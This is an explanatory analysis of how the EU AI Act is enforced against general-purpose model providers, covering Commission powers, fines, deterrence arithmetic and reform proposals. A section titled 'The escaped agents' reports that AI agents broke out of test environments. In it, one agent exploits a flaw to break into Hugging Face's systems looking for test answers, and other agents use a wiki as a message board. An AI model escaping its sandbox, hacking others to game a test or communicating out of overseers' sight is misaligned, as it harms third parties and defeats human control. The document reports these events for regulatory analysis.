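| 93 | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider has intentionally or negligently broken the rules or failed to comply with one of these requests |

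Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can request information from a provider without suspecting a breach. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants to know, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider must answer. It can have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible if their answer is wrong or incomplete.

An evaluation is more intrusive than a request for information. Before starting one, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but Article 92 of the AI Act does not require the Board to agree. If the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can start an evaluation without first requesting information.

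The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond, so a provider cannot slow the tests down. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's access, because the provider could otherwise see the test questions and train the model to handle them. The Regulation does not specify who pays for the computation, which could be expensive for long tests of AI agents.

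The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because many of the people who can test these models learned how by working with the companies. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

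Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can request three kinds of measures, with oddly uneven conditions. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but this point does not mention Article 55. It can request better safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has already given rise to serious concern. A restriction, withdrawal or recall would hurt the provider far more, yet the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. In practice, the principle of proportionality would make it hard to order a recall without strong evidence, and the most convincing evidence would usually come from an evaluation.

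The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall is also meant to return or disable what customers already have. For a model behind an API, both would probably mean blocking access from the EU. Neither would stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of these steps. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers safeguards during a dialogue that precedes an Article 93 request, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. This saves both sides a long dispute, and the Commission may settle some cases without deciding whether the original assessment was good enough.

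### Urgent cases

The implementing Regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can do this before it opens formal proceedings, on a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight. The measures can include preventing a provider from making a model available.

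The power to order interim measures is the closest the Commission comes to being able to block a release, but it has two weaknesses. First, it requires an apparent infringement, which is hard to show before release if most of the duties begin only when the model reaches the market. Second, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not expressly provide for interim measures, whereas the Digital Services Act does. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not grant. The Commission would answer that interim measures are part of the procedure it was supposed to lay down. No court has decided the point.

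### Larkfield under examination

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, released its model without restricting the advanced cyber functions because the model succeeded in only 3 of 10 test runs. The AI Office reads the Model Report and requests the results of every run. Larkfield replies that it did only ten. The answer is honest and complete, so it gives no grounds for a fine, but it does not establish that the model is below the 50% tier.

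The Office consults the Board and has experts repeat the test 100 times. The model succeeds in 55 runs, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 45% to 65%. Under a cautious Framework, the tier counts as reached and Larkfield should have restricted the functions. The Commission can now ask Larkfield to restrict them. If Larkfield offers to do so, the Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action.

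If Larkfield refuses the request, it risks a fine for that as well as one for the poor assessment. The Commission would first send its preliminary findings. Larkfield would then have at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and could ask to see the Commission's file. Few of the other steps have fixed time limits, and the model could stay on the market throughout unless the Commission ordered a restriction or an interim measure. The procedure protects companies from hasty decisions, but it is slow given that new models come out every few months.

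### How large can the fine be?

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover, then

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €15 million / 0.03 = €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company's turnover, the larger the share of it the maximum fine represents. A young laboratory with investors but hardly any customers could in theory face a fine larger than its annual sales, although every fine must be proportionate.

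Freshfields reads the 3% as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. This is the sensible reading because a company could otherwise lower the ceiling by naming a small subsidiary as the provider. The ceiling is based on the preceding year's turnover, so it lags behind a company's growth. If turnover doubles from €20 billion one year to €40 billion the next, the ceiling rises from €600 million to €1.2 billion the following year.

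The same maximum fine applies to a poor risk assessment, a misleading answer, a refusal to give access to the model, and a failure to carry out a measure the Commission requested. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code. It must also show intent or negligence, so a provider that worked carefully and still missed a danger should not be fined. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, but does not give the Commission the power to impose them on model providers.

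The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, or from the end of the breach if it continued. A request for information restarts this period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Who can raise the alarm?

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the provider. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, which would be 31 of the 60 experts if all the seats are filled.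 An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider under Article 89(2). According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, they must explain why they qualify, set out their case, and attach any evidence they have. They can't complain anonymously. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. These companies often notice when a model behaves differently from its documentation, though they may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

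Employees and contractors of model providers can use a separate whistleblower tool. It is anonymous, accepts reports in any EU language and lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Code's drafters had recommended such a channel in 2025. It could be especially useful for reporting internal decisions that leave no trace in a model's behaviour, such as an executive overruling the safety team.

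Victims of a model have no equivalent right to complain. The Office's general complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers. If criminals used Larkfield's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could write to the AI Office, but it could not file a formal complaint under Article 89(2) unless it also built an AI system on that model.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler was also well placed to know, since his firm represents providers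 of general-purpose models in the EU, and 29 August was a Saturday.

The requests covered two subjects. The first was safety and security, including protection of the models against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The second was training data. More than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office, and the Office asked them for these summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law.

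The figure of 30 refers to the companies asked about training data and copyright, not those asked about safety, and many of the 30 probably have no model with systemic risk. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety questions or said how many there were. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The absence of a request in August is therefore not evidence that the Office had lost interest in a company, and may even suggest continued interest.

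Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is slightly confusing. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for answering incorrectly, and the Commission needs a formal decision to compel an answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The model providers therefore had to answer despite the title. A company fined for not answering might still argue that the title misled it, so the Commission would be wise to choose a clearer one.

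### The escaped agents

The first hard case began before the Commission could take enforcement action. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet from its test environment, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the solutions to its test. Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet when they should have been isolated.

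The difference could matter for a fine, which requires intent or negligence. A company that leaves a connection open is easier to call negligent than one that fails to foresee an unknown flaw. But OpenAI was testing the same ability its agent used to get out, so the Commission could reasonably ask why a single flaw was enough to let it out.

Officials quoted by Foo (2026) on 31 July said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) connects OpenAI's incident report, which the Commission confirmed in September, to a different event, in which OpenAI's agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. This event has a clearer link to the EU than the attack on Hugging Face, an American company. But misuse of a wiki does not obviously count as a serious incident under the Act, so OpenAI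 may have reported more than it had to.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He warned that the law allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, but the Commission did not announce that it was considering a recall of any particular model.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

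Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Several legal experts conclude that the Act does not apply to the summer's breaches, because they happened during tests. The best argument for this view is that Article 2 defines the scope of the whole Act, so a provider has no duties under any later article for an activity outside that scope.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. Neither company meant to try out its model on somebody else's servers, so an accidental attack on a real company during a laboratory test does not fit this definition well.

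Article 55, however, suggests that the Act also applies before release, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". The word would otherwise seem to have little purpose. But "development" could refer more narrowly to lasting defects in a released model that come from how the company trained it, such as dangerous material in the data. On that reading, the provider must consider the model's development when it releases the model, but has no obligations for a model it never releases.

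A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face. This position has practical appeal because a model can harm the people whose systems it attacks whether or not it is on the market. It is harder to support from the text of the Act, whose scope for models depends mainly on whether a provider places them on the EU market. An escaped model has not been offered to anyone.

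The Commission's best textual support is probably its own explanation of what counts as placing on the market, which includes internal use that affects the rights of people in the EU. If an agent under test broke into a European company and read its customers' data, the Commission could argue that the provider's internal use had affected those rights. The provider would reply that it had used the model only in a test and that the break-in was an accident. Both arguments are reasonable, and it is difficult to predict which the Court of Justice would accept.

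The dispute may be narrower than it looks, because the exemption in Article 2(8) applies only before a model's release. A company testing a model already available in the EU would find the exemption much harder to rely on. Cornelißen, citing the German news site heise, notes that the Commission would not say in September which versions were available in the EU. The answer may differ between the incidents.

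The AI Office can also avoid the dispute by asking about the company's other models on the EU market, whose assessments the company must keep up to date. If one of its test models has defeated a security barrier, the company must consider whether its released models could do the same and whether its methods for assessing them are sound. The AI Office can demand answers to both questions under Article 91 without claiming that the Act covered the test itself. If the company later releases the tested model, its Model Report must also address the escape, so in that case the exemption only delays the company's accountability.

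A fine for the July events would face another obstacle, because Article 101, which allows fines, did not take effect until 2 August. The duties already applied in July, but EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a safer case if it could show a failure that continued into August, such as inadequate security or an assessment that the company should have updated after the breach.

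### From the October meeting to the November questions

On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel. According to Punto Informatico, she spoke of incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. That list goes beyond the two companies in most headlines and includes some of the testers the Code relies on. There is no public record of a qualified alert from the panel.

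A few days later, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that these requests had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the summer's breaches, and that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the August requests covered the same three subjects, which are general duties of every provider in the class.

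Her later account suggests that the AI Office asked specifically about the breaches only in November. She told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the initial requests and that the AI Office was analysing their replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the Office had then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves on Friday 6 November.

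The Office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. These facts will help determine whether the Act applies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the reports are right, the problem affects every assessment that relies on reading a model's reasoning or watching what it does after release.

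Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. This does not necessarily mean that either company broke the reporting duty, because no deadline starts until a provider knows its model was involved, and some of the events may not count as serious incidents. But a company that learns only from a newspaper that its agents have attacked somebody can hardly claim to be monitoring them well.

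Several news reports, including Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and one from Punto Informatico, call all this an investigation. The word is accurate in the everyday sense, but under the implementing Regulation the Commission must open proceedings before it can fine a provider, and it can use its other powers without doing so. In Lisbon, Virkkunen described requests for information as the normal first action and said investigations could follow. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer questions and are not yet accused of anything.

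Little had changed by early December. ANSA's *Virkkunen, 'pronti a usare poteri AI Act per modelli avanzati'* reported on 1 December that Virkkunen had promised to make full use of the powers over the most advanced models, but the agency also marked a version of the item as cancelled, so the statement needs confirmation. The next day the Commission sent new requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that generate fake nude images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* states that it sent them under the Digital Services Act, so they do not concern the duties of model providers.

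### Does the AI Office have enough people and access?

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Code's drafters had called for a safety unit of 100. If ten providers have models in the systemic-risk class, which is within the range the drafters assumed, the safety team has fewer than four people per provider. The team also has to follow research, prepare guidance and read incident reports.

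The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for the new enforcement tasks, but they depend on the EU budget for 2027. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have only 76 people. Some of the new staff will presumably have to work on AI systems, because this summer's amendment gave the Office more responsibility for them.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter management of AI risks, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems right for safety, although the Office can't ignore the 30 companies that have not published their training summaries. She also expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Four months in, the Office has asked many questions but has not publicly tested an answer. That pace is defensible if the replies are good, because the Office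 can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has already obtained is insufficient. But Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, said in September that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Testing capacity is harder to judge than staff numbers. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can bring in members of the scientific panel without a separate selection procedure. Access to models has improved. In May, KFGO reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model while Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide any. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Cornelißen. There is no sign that the Commission had to use Article 92 to obtain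 this access.

Voluntary access is quicker to arrange than a formal evaluation, but the company can influence its terms. It may offer a version of the model with all the safeguards switched on, or allow too few test runs for a firm conclusion. The implementing Regulation lets the Commission insist on better conditions, but the Commission needs staff who know which conditions to ask for.

Political pressure may also affect how willing the Commission is to use its powers. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Most of the providers that the AI Office has reason to examine are American. The Commission could legally impose a large fine on one of them, but it would have to expect a trade dispute as well as a court case.

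## Is self-assessment with fines a good substitute for prior approval?

Self-assessment backed by fines is a reasonable substitute for prior approval if the harm from a badly assessed model would build up slowly enough for the Commission to step in. It is a poor substitute if one release could cause a catastrophe, because a fine can't undo the damage and may be too small to deter the provider beforehand. Disagreements about prior approval are mostly about how likely such a catastrophe is and whether officials would assess a model better than its provider does.

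### Why let providers assess themselves?

A provider works with its model for months before anyone else sees it, so it knows what went into the training data, how earlier versions behaved, and whether the model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because its tools were set up badly. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, strongly criticises the Act's approach to systemic risk but concedes that entrusting the assessment to developers looks reasonable on the surface, given their expertise. A licensing authority would have to get most of its evidence from the provider anyway, as medicines regulators do from drug companies.

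Detailed rules also go out of date quickly when the science is new. Carey gives an example from EU fisheries law, which regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Experts later questioned the rule because catching mainly the large fish weakened the genetic stock. A licence for AI models would need criteria too, and companies would design their models and tests to meet those criteria even after researchers had found better ones. Under the Code, a provider can adopt a better test as soon as one is available.

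The AI Office also lacks the staff to license models, though the EU could hire more people, which weakens this argument against prior approval. The Office's safety unit has over 40 people, according to Virkkunen's figure in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Suppose ten providers each released four models a year that needed approval, and each approval took ten specialists three months. The Office would need 1,200 person-months a year, or 100 full-time specialists. Forty people could approve 16 of the 40 models if they did nothing else, and the queue would grow every year. The EU could fund more staff by charging for approvals. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees that companies pay.

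A queue for approval would hurt small companies most. A large company can sell its other products while it waits, but a start-up with one model and costs of €10 million a month would lose €30 million in a three-month queue. However, few start-ups can afford to train a model above the compute threshold, and the Code's requirements are already expensive for those that can. Delay would also hold back improvements, including safer versions of models already in use.

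Two further arguments favour self-assessment. First, a provider that assesses its own model remains responsible for the result, while a licensed provider could point to the official approval after an accident. Second, an EU licence would protect Europeans less than the approval of a medicine does, because a medicine harms the people who take it, while a criminal outside the EU could use an unlicensed model to attack a hospital in the EU.

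### When the assessor wants to sell

The company decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable, and it earns nothing from the model until it decides that they are. This incentive can affect the result even if nobody lies, because the company chooses the scenarios, the tests and the risk tiers, and a slight preference for release at each step can add up to a large error.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking" if companies can choose how to quantify risk. They write about AI systems, whose providers may try to get them into a lower risk class, but the same thing can happen with models. The Act does not specify how to combine the probability and the severity of harm. Suppose the invented company Larkfield sees a 50% chance that its model will contribute to €100 million of fraud in a year, and a 1 in 10,000 chance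 that it will contribute to an attack costing €500 billion. If Larkfield multiplies probability by severity, the two risks look equal:

0.5 × €100 million = €50 million

0.0001 × €500 billion = €50 million

Larkfield could then give the attack no more attention than the fraud. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would give the attack much higher priority. The Code does not expressly rule out the simple multiplication, so a provider could choose the method that suits it and still describe its assessment as quantitative.

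Carey makes the more fundamental criticism that the legislators did not know what harm the most capable models could do, and turned this uncertainty into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it. The test for high-impact capabilities only compares models with one another, and the compute threshold does not identify a danger either. The legislators therefore left the Code and the providers to define much of what systemic risk means. Carey quotes the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who wrote that such empty formulas "merely give the impression that something is happening". He expects providers to concentrate on risks they can measure, and cites the weaker treatment of fundamental rights in the Code's third draft.

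This criticism is too harsh on the final Code, which came out after Carey wrote. The Code names four compulsory risks and sets deadlines, tests and reporting requirements for them. But Carey is right to ask who decides what a vague definition means. A licensing authority would have to work with the same vague words, but it would decide each case itself, and a court could review its reasons. Over the years, its decisions would establish publicly what counts as systemic risk. Under self-assessment, most of these decisions remain in confidential reports.

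Carey also points out that a model usually causes harm through a product built on it, and that many such products fall outside the Act's high-risk class. Licensing would not solve this problem, because an authority that had approved the model would still know little about those products.

The best argument for prior approval is that some harm is irreversible. If Larkfield has a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million, whether its model causes €1 million of damage or €100 billion. Making Larkfield liable for the full €100 billion would hardly help, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little financial reason to prevent damage that exceeds its assets. The argument is especially strong for open weights, which the provider cannot recall. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November joint statement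 by the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, recommends letting lower-risk applications progress faster and requiring stronger testing for deployments that are difficult to reverse.

### How large a penalty makes it worth waiting?

A company that thinks only about money will delay a release to finish its assessment if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the Commission detects and punishes the poor assessment, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from releasing the model early.

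Suppose Larkfield needs two more months to test its model properly, and each month on the EU market would bring €15 million in extra profit. G is then €30 million. The fine can be at most €60 million, so waiting pays only if p is above 50%. If Larkfield puts p at 25%, the expected fine is €15 million and it makes more money by releasing early.

This assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed €20 million, Larkfield would gain more than it lost even if it were certain to be caught. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, and for them the maximum fine equals about 11 days of worldwide sales. If releasing early brings in more profit than that, a fine alone can't deter the company. AI Frontiers adds that many frontier companies spend far more than they earn, so they may treat a fine as a manageable cost of doing business.

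The calculation changes if the Commission can also withdraw the model. Suppose Larkfield would lose six months of extra profit (€90 million) on top of the maximum fine.

| What happens if the Commission finds out | Total loss | Expected loss at p = 25% | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine only | €60 million | €15 million | No |
| Maximum fine and six months' lost profit | €150 million | €37.5 million | Yes |
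| Maximum fine and two months' lost profit | €90 million | €22.5 million | No |

With a six-month withdrawal, waiting pays as soon as p exceeds 20%. The last row shows what happens if the Commission acts so late that Larkfield would have replaced the model two months later anyway. The threat of withdrawal therefore depends on speed. It also depends on whether Larkfield believes it. If Larkfield expects a six-month withdrawal in only a share q of the cases that end in a fine, waiting pays if

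0.25 × (60 + 90q) > 30

This is true only if q is above two-thirds. The Commission has not publicly withdrawn any model, so a company could reasonably assume that q is much lower. Withdrawal also does little harm to a company that publishes its weights and earns nothing from downloads.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. The figures support him, provided the order comes quickly. The Commission is clearly willing to fine technology companies, and Fortune (2026) counts billions of euros in fines in the week before enforcement of the AI Act began, all under other laws. But doubling p has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and the Commission can raise p without new legislation. It can interview a company's employees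 during an investigation, as WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* notes, and whistleblowers can tell it where to look.

The inequality leaves out damage to the company's reputation, claims for compensation, and the wish of many people who build these models to make them safe, all of which make waiting more attractive. It also leaves out overconfidence, which makes waiting less attractive. If Larkfield's managers sincerely believe that their tests are good enough, they don't expect any penalty, so raising the maximum fine will not change their decision and somebody else has to examine the tests.

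### What a yearly audit adds for online platforms

The EU has already tried combining self-assessment with an outside check in the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact, these services must assess the risks they create. The assessment covers illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections and civic debate, minors and public well-being. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage for model providers.

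Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, each platform must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has one month to explain how it will make them or justify not doing so. The platform must then publish its risk assessment and the audit report, although it can remove confidential information. The public therefore learns when an auditor has found fault with a platform, which the AI Act does not guarantee for models.

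Research on these rules is less encouraging. The 2026 version of Hacker and colleagues' paper reviews studies which found that the Digital Services Act lacks a core definition of systemic risk, leaving its meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. One study it cites, by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, describes a "convergence problem" in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can legitimately identify and model the same platform's risks in incompatible ways, and neither platforms nor regulators have a principled way to choose between them. This also limits auditors, who can check whether a platform did what it claimed but, without an agreed measure, cannot easily determine whether that was enough.

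These studies criticise how the rules define risk but do not measure whether the assessments and audits have reduced harm, so they can't show that a yearly audit is useless. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, even though only the AI Act formally defines it. They criticise the AI Act for tying the concept to the most advanced models.

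They also mention xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced intimate images of people without their consent, on a large scale, on the platform X, although X was already subject to the yearly audit. An audit mostly covers what a company did over the past year, while a new feature can cause serious harm within days. A useful audit of AI companies' assessments would therefore have to be timed to their releases rather than done once a year.

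### Checking the providers' figures

The most modest reform would leave the decision to release a model with the provider but let the EU verify the figures behind it. In November, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) joined two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in writing an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to check what providers claim about their compute and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations. Finland and Estonia have also asked for independent capacity to assess the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

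The political support is broader than that. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Article 55 already makes testing compulsory in the EU, but the EU has no routine way of checking whether the results are right.

The AI Office could check a provider's compute estimate against the provider's records of which chips it ran and for how long. Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP but ran 10,000 H100 chips for two months. At the speed the Commission assumes, those chips could have done about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider would have to explain what else it used them for.

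The Office could also repeat a random sample of a provider's tests. If a provider reports 200 test results and 20 of them are wrong, repeating ten tests at random gives the Office about a two in three chance of catching at least one wrong result. The computation would often be cheap. If a million tokens cost €10, the ten billion tokens needed for 100 runs of Larkfield's cyber test would cost €100,000. Specialists who can set up the tests and interpret the results would cost much more, and so would secure access to the models.

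Verification makes the Office less dependent on the provider's word and raises p in the deterrence calculation, but it does not change the provider's criteria. If Larkfield has set its tier too high, the Office may end up confirming only that a dangerous model stayed below it.

### EU experts inside the laboratories

Hungary has proposed something much closer to prior approval. In October, it published an informal discussion paper suggesting a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the experts could get involved while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess its risks, and slow or stop the development of models they considered too risky. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, laboratories would be required to have independent evaluators present, and Calea Europeană reports that Hungary wants them vetted and security-cleared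 in advance.

The proposal addresses the problem that fines come too late. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which mostly fall outside the Act. The experts would see the failed tests and internal arguments as well as the finished report.

However, placing five experts in each of ten laboratories would take 50 people, more than the AI Office's whole safety unit. The experts might come to see the developers as colleagues, so the EU would have to rotate them, and every extra person with access to an unreleased model is a security risk. The legal obstacle is larger, because most of the laboratories are outside the EU, which can't simply send officials into their offices. The EU could make access a condition of selling models in Europe, but that would require new legislation and would probably provoke the American government.

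Companies could agree to something similar voluntarily. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed involving independent outside experts in development and testing. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian technology minister, welcomes such ideas but told the news agency MTI that voluntary commitments are not enough. Anthropic's record supports him. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that Amodei committed the company to embedded outside evaluators only a few days later. The commitment is welcome, but Anthropic could reverse its position again just as quickly.

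### A public list of judgement calls

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the points where a provider must make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. The AI Office would be responsible for the list. Each provider would have to show where its decisions fall on the list and give its reasons, but the Office would not prescribe what to decide.

Her most useful example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose Larkfield's model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its success rate is 30% if Larkfield counts refusals as failures, 50% if it leaves them out, and 70% if it counts them as successes, as OpenAI did. If the tier begins at 50%, this choice determines whether the model reaches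 it. OpenAI chose the cautious option, but a reader who sees only the final percentage could easily miss that refusals can be counted in other ways.

The taxonomy would make such decisions visible and let the Office compare them across providers. It would also partly answer Carey, because the meaning of systemic risk would develop in public instead of in confidential files. It would require little beyond staff time. However, companies could fill in the list with standard phrases, and they would have to withhold details that might help attackers.

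Disclosure does not stop a release, however. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and it released the model anyway. A public entry for that decision would have made it easier to criticize, but OpenAI could still have released the model.

### A compulsory outside audit

The EU could also require an independent audit of every assessment, as it does for large platforms. The Code already asks Signatories, with exceptions, to have outside evaluators test the model. An auditor would instead examine the company's work, including whether it reported all its test runs, followed its own Framework and drew a conclusion that its results support. An audit would address the conflict of interest and catch honest mistakes, which fines do not prevent. The requirement would also apply to companies that have not signed the Code.

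An audit works only if the auditor can understand what the company did. Christoph argues that providers need requirements clear enough for an evaluator in one country to produce results that a regulator in another can interpret. The EU would therefore need a common format for test results before it could rely on audits, and Martino Lena's taxonomy could supply part of that format.

The audit fee would be affordable. Ten auditors working 40 days at €1,500 a day each would cost €600,000 in total. But a provider that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a more lenient one next time. The EU could avoid this by having providers pay into a common fund and letting the AI Office assign the auditors. Finding enough qualified auditors would be harder, since many work for the providers or hope to.

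The main cost depends on when the audit happens. If it delays Larkfield's release by two months, Larkfield loses €30 million, or 50 times the fee. An audit after release avoids this loss but comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. A sensible compromise would be to audit models before release only if they could cause exceptional harm or the provider intends to publish their weights, and to audit the rest afterwards. The AI Office would have to define exceptional harm itself, because a provider could otherwise avoid the early audit by raising its own tiers.
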